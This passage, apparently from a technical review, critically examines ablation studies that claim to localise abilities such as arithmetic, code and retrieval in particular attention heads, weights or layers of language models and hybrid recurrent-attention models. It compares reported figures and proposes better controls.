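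The figure of 100 to 400 evaluations excludes tuning. Bair and colleagues chose the number of evaluations and the share of heads to remove separately for each model and task, by trying several combinations and keeping the one that found the heads whose removal lowered performance most. Their recommended starting grid has nine combinations, which take 1,800 evaluations in total if each starts from scratch. That is more than testing every head once, so the method saves evaluations mainly for someone who already has good settings.

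The quick search also finds less damaging sets than the greedy one, especially for rhyming. These are the losses in Llama 3.1 8B after removing the five heads from one run of each search, in percentage points, or as a percentage of the intact model's count for swearing:

| Search | Evaluations | GSM8K | MBPP (code) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
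| Each head tested once | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Compressed sensing | 100 to 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

### Five heads in six models

Bair and colleagues repeated the experiment in six models. Five heads make up between 0.3% and 1% of each model's heads. The table gives scores averaged over repeated runs, and the general score is again the average of HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC and MMLU.

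| Model | GSM8K before and after removing maths heads | Change in general score | MBPP before and after removing code heads | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | −1.0 | 58.4% → 46.7% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | −1.3 | 46.2% → 35.8% | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | −1.0 | 32.2% → 25.3% | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | −0.2 | 36.0% → 0.0% | −2.2 |
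| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | −1.0 | 37.6% → 2.7% | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | −0.7 | 53.6% → 4.6% | −1.8 |

In mathematics, every model loses about half or more of its GSM8K score. The losses range from 23 points in Llama 3.2 1B to about 60 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the general score falls by about a point or less.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, because ablating the same number of heads lowers their scores by more points, but the reported figures don't support this well. Llama 3.2 1B loses fewer points on GSM8K than the 8B model only because its original score was lower. It loses 69% of that score, while the 8B model loses 52% of its own. Among the Qwen models, the 14B version loses the fewest points.

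On the code benchmark MBPP, the Llama models lose only about a fifth of their score after ablation, while the Qwen models lose nearly all of it. Even before ablation, the 3B Qwen model beats both larger ones, which suggests that some answers lose marks for how the model presents them. Every run of the ablated 14B model scored exactly zero, which looks more like a failure to produce code that the test can run than a loss of programming skill.

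Removing the code heads also does more harm than the average suggests. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the general score fell by 3.7 points, mostly because HellaSwag fell from 80.4% to 71.3%.

The case for general code heads depends on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A similar loss on a second coding test would be good evidence that a set of heads serves code in general. In the 8B model, removing the heads found with MBPP cut the HumanEval score by about 16 points, more than the loss on MBPP. The HumanEval loss was 4 points in the 3B model and 2 points, or about three of the 164 problems, in the 1B model. Bair and colleagues give no HumanEval scores for the Qwen models, where the effect on MBPP was largest.

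The two other abilities, swearing and rhyming, had homemade tests and gave unstable results. Removing five heads reduced the number of swear words by 22% to 80%, depending on the model, and in two of the models the standard deviation across runs was about 30 points. The rhyming test has 113 prompts. The intact Llama 3.1 8B passed 65.5% of them, and scores fell by 17 to 33 points across models. Much of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B came from single heads. Removing L11H2 alone cut swearing by 82%, and removing L0H29 alone lowered the rhyming score by 19 points. In the same model, the method found only weak localisation for the hazardous knowledge in WMDP.

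### Heads that damage many tasks

The search doesn't return only task-specific heads. Some heads came up for several tasks, and Bair and colleagues removed these "universal" heads from their lists before measuring how specific the rest were. Nearly all the universal heads are in the first or second layer. This table shows the effect of removing four of them, one at a time, in percentage points:

| Model and head | Mathematics | Code | General score |
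|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | −1.9 |

L0H31 directs almost all of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suggest that it helps set up a common pattern in which other heads also direct spare attention there. Removing L1H29 made the model repeat sentences on GSM8K and answer every MBPP question with the same function, a test for whether a number is prime.

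Removing L1H31 reduces Arithmetic from 85.3% to zero but lowers MMLU by only 0.2 points, so a researcher who used only MMLU as a control would have called it a nearly perfect arithmetic head. Averaging four general tests is enough to show that L1H31 is not specific to arithmetic, but the same average would not rule out L0H27 in Qwen 2.5 14B as a maths head. Removing L0H27 lowers the mathematics score by 20 points and the general score by only 2, but it also destroys performance on code.

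The maths heads have not clearly passed that test. The detailed results include their effect on mathematics and the four general tests, but not on code, swearing or rhyming. This gap matters most for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has the largest loss on GSM8K in the study. Four of the five maths heads listed for it are in the first two layers, where most universal heads are, and one of them, L0H25, is also on its list of rhyming heads. Measuring the maths heads' effect on code, and the code heads' effect on mathematics, would show whether the two abilities depend on different heads.

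### Do different searches find the same heads?

In Llama 3.1 8B, all four versions of the search put L15H13 and L16H21 among their top five heads for GSM8K. (The fourth version is compressed sensing without the rule that each head be removed about equally often.) The lists otherwise overlap little, with 11 different heads among them. For code, the four lists contain 16 different heads, and only L24H31 is on all of them. Yet removing the heads on any one of these lists lowers the MBPP score by 9 to 20 points, so a drop in the score is weak evidence that a search has found *the* code heads.

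Bair and colleagues took the heads that did the most damage when removed alone and checked how many the quick search recovered. With 100 evaluations, it recovered on average half of the top two and a third of the top five. With 300, it recovered two-thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. This is far better than chance, which would recover about one head in 200.

The low figures are unsurprising given how little data the search collects about each head. With 100 evaluations that each remove 2% of the heads, a given head is off only about twice, along with some 20 others each time. A harmless head can look important because it was off at the same time as L15H13. Bair and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how few heads matter. Removing just L15H13 and L16H21 lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. The other three heads on each list have much smaller effects, so they are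 hard to rank.

### What the two main heads do

In a summary for the public, Bair and colleagues write that five heads "can be responsible for a model's ability to do math". In the paper, they describe the heads more carefully, as necessary but not sufficient. Studies of the mechanism suggest that "ability to do math" is too broad a description of what the heads contribute.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-3-8B on bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Three attention heads mattered for all four operations: two that attend to the numbers, and L2H2, which attends to the operator. To test whether these heads also pick up information from earlier tokens, the researchers blocked that information from reaching the position each head reads. Performance did not change, so each head seems to copy a single token's information to the end of the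 prompt.

The calculation happens later. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream, and these worked only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. The parts of the circuit that operate there are MLPs, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough for high performance. Most of these neurons implement simple rules of thumb. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such small increases add up to the right answer. On problems to which a rule applied, zeroing all the neurons that implement it cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

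*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found similar rules at the fetching stage. It breaks the attention in Llama 3.1 8B into finer units, and each arithmetic unit fetches only certain numbers, according to several unrelated patterns. Fetching therefore involves more than copying, but it is still separate from working out the answer.

None of the lists for GSM8K or Arithmetic includes L2H2, the head that reads the operator. The model needs the operator to tell 42 + 17 from 42 − 17, so it must have another way to get it. Ablation reveals the two number-fetching heads because nothing else replaces them well, but this doesn't make them more central to arithmetic than a part with a backup.

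A word problem also requires the model to work out which calculation to do. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests this separately from the calculation. In one problem, the model must find how much Weng earns in 50 minutes at 12 dollars an hour. A second version gives only the calculation, 12 × (50/60). A third keeps the wording of the problem but replaces the numbers with letters, so the answer is the expression $x \times (y/60)$ and no calculation is needed. Allowing four models to write out their working raised accuracy by 63 points on the original GSM8K problems and by 59 on the bare calculations, but by only 7 on the version with letters. A model that sets up the problems fairly well can therefore still get a low GSM8K score because it calculates poorly.

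Cheng and colleagues then traced the two steps in Llama-3 8B, using simple problems that the model answers directly. At the last position, the choice of operation appears in layers 13 and 14, the numbers appear in layers 15 and 16, and the answer forms around layer 18. Patching demonstrates this order. Suppose one problem calls for 5 + 3 and another for 11 − 7. Copying the first problem's layer-14 state into the second makes the model favour 18, which is 11 + 7, so only the operation has transferred. Copying the state from a later layer transfers the numbers too, and the answer becomes 8.

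L15H13 and L16H21 are in the two layers where the numbers arrive. If this account is right, removing these heads leaves the model able to choose the operation but without the numbers to apply it to. GSM8K scores would then fall because the model miscalculates, even if it still reasons correctly about the problem. The account is based on one-step and two-step problems solved without written working, whereas the model writes out its working on GSM8K. But that working contains many expressions like "16 − 3 − 4 =", where the same heads could supply the numbers.

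The version with letters would be a good test of whether "mathematical reasoning" is the right label for the heads. If the ablated model still writes the right expression, the heads are used for calculating with numbers, not for mathematical reasoning. If it fails, they do something more general than fetching numbers.

"Maths heads" can also mean different things in different models. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the five heads found with GSM8K cut the GSM8K score by more than two-thirds but lowered the Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so bare calculation hardly depends on them. None of the five were among the heads found with Arithmetic. In the 3B model, the two lists share two heads, and removing the GSM8K heads cut the Arithmetic score from 68.3% to 14.7%.

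### The same benchmark, a different location

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, reached a very different conclusion about where Llama 3.2 1B does mathematics. They searched for individual weights instead of heads, and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. They selected the highest-scoring weights on GSM8K, excluding those that also scored highly on a test of reading or general knowledge. Zeroing the selected weights, 1.5% to 1.8% of the model, eliminated nearly all its performance on GSM8K. Its scores on the other tests fell about as much as they did after zeroing the same number of random weights.

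These weights lie roughly evenly across the layers, and Christ and colleagues infer that the model spreads mathematical reasoning throughout its parameters. Bair and colleagues use the same benchmark to argue that it is concentrated in a few heads. The weights and the heads could both be necessary, because a long computation can fail at many points and different searches can find different ones, but the two accounts of where the reasoning is located conflict.

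Across the five models in the study, removing weights found with GSM8K also ruined performance on two other mathematics benchmarks, MATH and MathQA. This is one advantage the weights have over the heads as candidates for a general mathematical ability. However, in an example from Christ and colleagues, the pruned model's answer to a GSM8K problem was incoherent while its answers to multiple-choice questions still made sense, so it may have lost the ability to write out long working rather than the ability to calculate.

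Christ and colleagues also did the opposite of ablation, multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 in the smaller models and 1.01 in the largest. This improved GSM8K performance by 4% to 17% without noticeable harm to other scores. The improvement is useful evidence because few arbitrary changes raise a score, though almost any damage can lower one.

### When removing heads raises the score

Removing heads can also raise a score. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for such heads in three models with about three billion parameters. They removed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of them. They chose the best combination before testing it on new questions.

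In SmolLM3, removing at most three of the 576 heads raised accuracy on Arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5%. The test had 1,000 new problems, so the ablated model solved 131 more, far too many to be due to chance. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on Arithmetic and from 47.8% to 53.0% on MBPP. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points, and some amounted to very few questions, such as SmolLM3's gain of eight problems out of 500 on MBPP. The reported scores cover only the task used in each search, so we can't tell from them whether the models got worse at anything else.

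To explain how training could produce a head that makes a model worse at a task, Nguyen and colleagues analyse a tiny attention model with three heads. It learns two tasks from inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$, each of which is randomly +1 or −1. In task A, the model receives $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $bV$. In task B, it receives $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $aU + cW$. So $U$ is useful in task B and a distraction in task A. The model can only multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results, which gives average squared errors of

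$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

where $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on $U$, $V$ and $W$. The best value of $w_0$ is 0 for task A and $a$ for task B, so training on both settles halfway, at $a/2$. If $a$ is 2, then $w_0$ is 1 and each task has an error of 1.

Each weight is the sum of contributions from the three heads. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if training starts from small random values, nearly all of each weight ends up in a single head, and chance determines which one. The probability that the head for $U$ handles neither of the other inputs is $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. In that case, removing the head sets $w_0$ to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

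The trained model was already the best compromise between the two tasks, so removing the head improves one task at the expense of the other. Nguyen and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the gains in real language models. In SmolLM3, the removed heads might instead have made the model less likely to start its answer with the number.

Removing heads from SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic score. The natural explanation is that the rest of the model could already solve the extra problems and the heads were interfering. If a model can have an ability that its score doesn't show, the same could be true after an ablation that lowers the score, so a fall is weaker evidence that the ablation removed the ability.

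Suppose head P adds 3 to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, head Q subtracts 2, and the rest of the model adds 1. The intact model has a difference of 2 and answers correctly. Without P, the difference is −1 and the answer is wrong, so P would appear necessary in an ablation study. Without both P and Q, the difference is 1 and the answer is right again. The rest of the model can do the task on its own, and P is needed only to outweigh Q.

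Llama 3.1 8B loses 41 points on GSM8K when its five maths heads are removed. If removing a few more heads recovered most of those points, the five would matter mainly because they offset the effects of other heads. Researchers could search for such heads using the regression from Bair and colleagues. A positive estimate in that regression marks a head whose removal seemed to help, so those heads are a good place to start.

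## Is retrieval located only in the attention layers of hybrid models?

Retrieval is the ability to find a piece of information earlier in the prompt and reproduce it. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) concludes that hybrid models retrieve "exclusively" with their attention layers. Its main evidence is that ablating attention reduced the score on one retrieval test to zero. Later experiments confirm that the attention layers do most of the retrieval. But several hybrids also need their recurrent layers for retrieval, and in some of them the recurrent layers retrieve information themselves.

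### Why attention should be better at exact recall

An attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it has read. At each later token, it searches the keys for matches and copies the corresponding values. This cache grows with the text. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, calculate that it takes up 134 megabytes in Llama 3.2 1B after 4,096 tokens. A recurrent layer instead merges each token into a state of fixed size. In a hybrid version of the same model that keeps a quarter of the attention heads, the recurrent states take up about 3 megabytes in total.

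A fixed size limits how much a model can copy. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values. To reproduce any string of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the model needs a different state for each of the $V^n$ possible strings, so

$$b \ge n \log_2 V$$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that models with a fixed-size state can copy strings only up to a limited length, whereas a two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially long relative to its size.

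For short texts the limit is far off. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a string of 4,096 tokens contains less than 9 kilobytes of information, which would fit easily into 3 megabytes. The harder problem is picking out one item. Leaving aside scaling factors, these are the outputs at position $t$ of a head in Mamba-2, a common type of recurrent layer, and of an attention head:

$$y_t^{\text{recurrent}} = \sum_{s \le t} d_{s,t}\,(q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s, \qquad y_t^{\text{attention}} = \sum_{s \le t} \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r}}\, v_s$$

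Here $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value of token $s$, $q_t$ is the query, a vector that represents the information to retrieve, and $d_{s,t}$ shrinks older contributions. Suppose the query matches the right token with a score of 10 and each of 999 other tokens with a score of 1. Without the shrinking, the right token has a weight of 10 out of 1,009 in the recurrent sum, or about 1%. In the attention head, the exponential raises its share to 89%.

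Training can make the keys overlap less, but a fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of keys that don't overlap. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports that Mamba, a purely recurrent model, can fail to pick out information even when the size of its state is not the problem.

### One needle and one question

Michalak and Abreu tested RecurrentGemma at 2 and 9 billion parameters and Jamba-Mini-1.6 at 51 billion. About a third of RecurrentGemma's layers are attention layers, compared with 4 of Jamba's 32.

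In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the needle was always the same sentence, which recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day, and the question asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco. The 100 prompts differed only in length, up to 4,096 tokens, and in how deep the needle lay among essays by Paul Graham. Each answer earned up to five points for matching the needle's wording, and the "accuracy" is the average score as a percentage. An answer that gave the whole recommendation but left out the start of the sentence earned three points.

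To decide which attention heads to keep, Michalak and Abreu calculated the entropy of each head's attention:

$$H(A) = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and a head that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits. They kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy in each attention layer and set the outputs of the others to zero.

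Low entropy is an imperfect sign of retrieval, because a head that always attends to the first token also has near-zero entropy. The selection happens while the model runs, so different prompts can keep different heads. Keeping 15% of the heads therefore doesn't identify a fixed set that does the retrieving.

Both RecurrentGemma models scored zero with no attention heads left. Their scores did not recover when Michalak and Abreu gave them the context and question twice. This repetition can help a recurrent layer because it has already processed the question when it reads the context again.

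A more targeted experiment on the smaller RecurrentGemma is better evidence that retrieval depends on attention, because it leaves most of the attention in place. The intact model scored 50.3%. Hiding just the needle from attention while the model wrote its answer reduced the score to 3.7%, and hiding everything except the needle raised it to 85.7%.

Michalak and Abreu also tested Jamba on two broader benchmarks:

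| Attention heads kept in each layer | Change on GLUE | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | −9.1 points | about −6 points |
| None | −6.6 points | about −42 points |

The small loss on GLUE suggests that Jamba can still process short texts without attention. The collapse on MMLU fits the claim too, since matching an answer to its letter on MMLU requires retrieval, as Bick, Xing and Gu found in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025). On GLUE, however, keeping five heads per layer was worse than keeping none. Michalak and Abreu take this as a sign that entropy is not the best way to choose heads.

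### The figures for Jamba

According to the abstract, models with 15% of their heads keep near-perfect retrieval and 84% of their MMLU performance. The MMLU figure doesn't match the table. Removing all attention lowered Jamba's score by about 42 points, to near the 25% expected from guessing, so the intact model must have scored roughly 67%. A six-point drop from there would leave about 91% of its performance.

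*Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, the bachelor's thesis by Michalak on which the paper is based, reports losses at $k = 5$ of 7.4% on MMLU and 16.4% on the needle test. A 16.4% loss leaves about 84%, so the abstract probably gives the needle result as the MMLU result. If so, with 15% of its heads, Jamba kept over 90% of its MMLU performance but only about 84% of its retrieval performance, which is not near-perfect.

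The paper also gives three thresholds for Jamba, which mostly refer to different things. Michalak and Abreu ran every ablation in two versions. In the first, they removed heads only while the model wrote its answer, and in the second, they also removed them while it read the prompt. In both versions the score began to fall steeply at $k = 6$. They give $k = 4$ as the tipping point for the first version and $k = 5$ as the lowest setting with good retrieval in the second. The only real contradiction is the paper's statement that the score drops sharply to zero at $k = 6$. The thesis reports that Jamba scored around 3% even with no attention, while the paper gives 0%.

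### What a score of zero leaves open

These results show that the models need attention for this test. Showing that *only* attention performs retrieval would require a double dissociation, which means also intervening on the recurrent layers. Michalak and Abreu instead judged the recurrent layers by how the models performed without attention, when those layers were receiving input unlike any they had been trained on.

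The RecurrentGemma models' average of zero is surprising because it means they scored nothing on any prompt, even 250-token prompts with the needle at the end of the context. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that recurrent layers are good at skills that need very little context, and that attention becomes necessary for recall beyond a few hundred tokens. Bick and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B without attention, and it still scored 13.2% on looking up values in a list and 27.7% on extracting facts from web pages.

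Michalak and Abreu infer that recurrent layers in hybrids never learn to retrieve, because the attention layers already do it. But the ablated models may instead have been too damaged to use what their recurrent layers had stored. Having the same ablated models write a sentence about something that isn't in the prompt could help distinguish these explanations. Michalak and Abreu have no such control. They ran GLUE and MMLU only on Jamba, and both benchmarks compare the likelihoods of given options, so a model can do well on them without being able to write.

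The evidence is mixed. With attention removed during both reading and writing, the smaller RecurrentGemma answered the question about San Francisco by repeating "I am a programmer". But in an earlier study of the same model, *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, Zani, Michalak and Abreu report that completely deactivating attention heads had only a modest effect on the general quality of its text.

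The scoring could also miss weak retrieval. An ablated model that still gave "sandwich" a slightly higher probability than "burrito" would score zero if it wrote about something else.

One result hints at a role for the recurrent state. When generating text, RecurrentGemma can attend only to the last 2,048 tokens, yet the smaller model sometimes reproduced needles from further back. These cases account for the 3.7% that remained when the needle was hidden. Michalak suggests that the first word of the answer was enough for the model to produce the rest, or that the cached vectors of nearer tokens had picked up the information while the model read the text. The recurrent states could also have carried it, but the experiments don't test this.

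### Removing recurrent components

Bick and colleagues ablated both kinds of component on a retrieval task. They first removed each of the 512 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B, one at a time, and measured how well the model could still look up a value in a list of key-value pairs. They then built hybrids by keeping only the most important heads and replacing the rest with recurrent heads, and trained these hybrids to imitate the original model. Keeping just ten attention heads raised accuracy on the lookup task from 13.2% to 99.0%, while scores on tests of knowledge barely changed. This is strong evidence that attention is important for retrieval, because the models without those heads had the same kind of training and still could not do the task well.

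Bick and colleagues then ablated the heads of a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, one at a time. Removing any one of 11 attention heads or 5 recurrent heads brought accuracy below 70%. Most of these critical heads were attention heads, but removing one recurrent head, L9H22, reduced accuracy to 1.6%, and only three of the 512 heads lowered it further when removed. With a cutoff of 80% instead of 70%, the counts would have been 14 attention heads and at least 20 recurrent heads.

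Reducing the recurrent state from 64 dimensions to 4, with the same 20 attention heads in place, also lowered accuracy on the lookup task, from 99.3% to 72.6%. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval in their hybrids is not fully separate from the recurrent part.

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed entire layer types from two small hybrid models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers, while every block of Falcon-H1-0.5B contains both kinds side by side.

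| Model | Removed | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 48.9% | 35% | 51.6% | 7.6 |
| | Recurrent layers | 25.0% | 0% | 26.8% | 268,337 |
| | Attention layers | 21.4% | 0% | 34.1% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 56.8% | 40% | 51.2% | 5.6 |
| | Recurrent paths | 22.4% | 3% | 26.5% | 295 |
| | Attention paths | 22.8% | 0% | 36.9% | 17.7 |

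Qwen3.5-0.8B scores zero on GSM8K when either its attention layers or its recurrent layers are removed, so a score of zero doesn't establish that an ability is located only in the removed layers. The more sensible reading is that the model needs both types to solve these problems. This still tells us little about what either type contributes, because removing six random layers left an average score of 20.6% across five benchmarks, close to the 21.0% left after removing the six attention layers.

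Borobia and colleagues used short prompts and no retrieval tasks, so their results don't directly contradict Michalak and Abreu's. The results do show how easily a hybrid's score on a demanding test drops to zero when the model loses a whole group of layers.

Their random ablations also point to one recurrent layer. Over five draws of six Qwen layers, perplexity averaged 41,154, nearly all of it from a single draw that included the model's first layer, which is recurrent. The other four draws averaged about 350.

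### Necessary without retrieving

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the first recurrent layer is also essential for retrieval. Their prompts list eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and ask for the value of one key. In two Qwen3.5 models and one IBM Granite model, removing the first layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less, even though every attention layer was intact. Someone who ran only this ablation might conclude that the models retrieve with their first layer.

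The first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, all of them recurrent, are necessary for retrieval on this task but don't do the retrieving. When Zeng and colleagues replaced them with a linear function that processes each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%. Such a function can't retrieve anything from elsewhere in the prompt, so the layers only had to re-encode each token in a form that later layers could use.

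Another group of recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B, layers 16 to 18, comes just before the attention layer that first looks up the answer. The output of these layers can change which question the model answers, even though removing them left accuracy at 100%, which would usually suggest that they are irrelevant. Zeng and colleagues took the layers' output at the last token of a prompt that asked about "banana" and patched it into a prompt with the same list that asked about "ginger". In 99% of such pairs, the model then answered the first prompt's question.

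These recurrent layers provide the information that determines what the attention layer looks up. When they are removed, later attention layers can still recover the answer using a weaker signal in later recurrent layers, so ablation does not detect the contribution of the removed layers. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has less of this redundancy, and removing the corresponding layers cut its accuracy to 13%.

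Whether the recurrent layers "retrieve" here depends partly on the definition. Attention copies the value out of the list, but if retrieval also includes working out which value to copy, the recurrent layers do an important part of it.

### Recurrent layers that retrieve

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, tested whether recurrent layers can also supply the fact itself. In one of their stories, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. To say where the ball is, the model has to work out that Alice has it and then find where Alice is.

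Kale and colleagues tested the recurrent layers after a model's last attention layer by replacing their states with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had changed places. The attention layers' contributions all still indicated the garden. If the final recurrent layers merely passed on the attention layers' answer, replacing their states should have made no difference.

The swap raised the odds of "kitchen" in four of the seven hybrids, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. This usually wasn't enough to change the answer, because attention had already given "garden" a large lead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the swap increased the share of stories with "kitchen" as the top answer by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H and by 1 to 11 points in the other three of those four models.

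In Nemotron-H, four attention layers still accounted for 95% of the step from "Alice" to an answer in one task, and 86% in the task with people and places. The remaining 14% came from outside those layers, and the needle test would not have detected it because it scores only the words that the model writes.

One of the three hybrids that showed no effect was RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu also used. Its state is a plain vector, without the key-and-value structure that lets a Mamba-2 layer look something up. Michalak and Abreu's claim may therefore be right for RecurrentGemma but not for hybrids in general. This difference in architecture isn't the whole explanation, though, since two models with Mamba-2 layers also showed no effect.

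### A narrower claim and how to test it

The evidence indicates that the hybrids tested so far depend on attention to find and copy exact wording from a long prompt, and that a small share of the attention heads can do most of this retrieval. The recurrent layers prepare the tokens and help direct the search, and in some models they also retrieve facts from their own states.

Even this version comes mostly from tests in which the model has to find one item that the question clearly identifies. Other kinds of retrieval could give different results:

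- **Short distances.** The fact could lie 10, 50 or 200 tokens before the question. If recurrent layers in hybrids retrieve anything without attention, they should do it here.
- **Position.** The model could have to name the fifth item in a list. *Retrievit* (2026) found that hybrids match or beat transformers at finding the words that follow a given phrase, but that transformers remain better at retrieval by position. The two tasks may well depend on different components.
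- **Recognition.** The model could choose whether the text recommended a sandwich or a burrito. The logit difference between the two words would reveal a vague memory that exact matching misses.
- **Varied needles.** Each prompt could contain several similar facts with random details, such as the codes to five different safes. The model would then have to select the right one, and a result could not depend on the wording of a single sentence.

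Swapping stored information between prompts would test whether retrieval happens "exclusively" in attention layers better than zeroing layers does. Researchers could take two prompts of equal length, one recommending a sandwich in the park and the other soup at the harbour, and swap only the recurrent states before the model answers. If the model retrieves only through attention, its recommendation should stay the same, because its attention cache hasn't changed. They could then swap only the caches and check that the recommendation changes. These swaps would show where the fact is stored when the model answers, but not which layers helped put it there, because a late layer's cache depends on the output of earlier recurrent layers.

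## Was the capability located, or only the answer format?

Every test of a capability has an answer format, and an ablation that breaks the format can look just like one that removes the capability. Bick and colleagues found a clear case in their 2025 study of recurrent models and transformers. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two. The pruned model still scored 66% on MMLU, close to the full model's 68%. Zeroing one of those two heads, L17H24, then lowered the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The average on six other benchmarks of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39%.

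A researcher who tested only MMLU could easily have concluded that L17H24 stores knowledge, because MMLU consists of exam questions. Adding HellaSwag as a control would probably have made this mistake more convincing, because HellaSwag is one of the six benchmarks whose average held steady, and the head would have seemed specific to knowledge.

### How the model finds the letter

An MMLU question lists four options labelled A to D, and the model has to answer with a letter. One question asks for the central node of an 802.11 wireless network, and the right answer is "B. Access Point". Bick and colleagues describe two steps:

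1. **Gather.** At the line break that ends each option, head L16H22 attends to the tokens of that option and condenses them into one vector.
2. **Aggregate.** At the end of the prompt, head L17H24 attends to the four line breaks, gives most weight to the one after the right option, and copies its contents, which include the letter.

To test this account, they let the gather head attend only to the tokens within each option and the aggregate head only to the line breaks. MMLU accuracy did not change. Removing the gather head alone did as much damage as removing the aggregate head, since neither works without the other.

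Neither step supplies the fact that an access point is the central node; earlier layers have to supply it. The heads produce the letter for a choice the model can already make. The six other benchmarks don't need a letter, because the evaluation program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each answer.

The heads also matter for tasks without answer letters. Bick and colleagues gave the intact model lists of pairs such as "scallops:84" and asked for the value of one key. With 20 pairs, accuracy was 85.6%. It fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. "Retrieval from the prompt" therefore describes what the heads do better than "multiple choice", and much better than "knowledge".

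The steady 39% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pruned model's accuracy could fall only about six points before reaching chance. Two of the six benchmarks offer two options and the others offer four, so guessing would average about 33%.

Results from unpruned models are more convincing. In Llama 3.2 3B, disabling 20 retrieval heads cut the MMLU score from 60.3% to 32.2%, but the average on the same six benchmarks only fell from 60.5% to 58.7%. The GSM8K score fell from 28.7% to 9.1%, so a search that used only GSM8K could have labelled some of these heads as maths heads.

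Bick and colleagues also ran one set of science questions, ARC Challenge, in two formats. Disabling the same 20 heads lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 50.0% when the model had to write its answer in a conversation, but only from 45.5% to 42.0% when the evaluation program compared the probabilities of the answer texts. If guessing scores 25%, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in the first format and a sixth in the second. The questions were the same, so a loss of scientific knowledge can't explain the difference.

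Bick and colleagues also conclude that a model can do well on MMLU with limited knowledge, because the pruned model scored 66% there and close to chance on the knowledge benchmarks. This seems too strong. A model can't work out what the central node of a wireless network is by retrieving text from the prompt, so the first 18 layers must contain a good deal of knowledge. The other benchmarks also test format, since they require the model to assign sensible probabilities to whole phrases. The 14 missing layers probably help with that, so the low scores may partly reflect the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

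### Choosing an answer and naming it

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also distinguishes producing the answer letter from finding the correct answer. It attributes producing the letter to a small set of attention heads, and finds that models promote the letter in much the same way across tasks, even when their accuracy differs.

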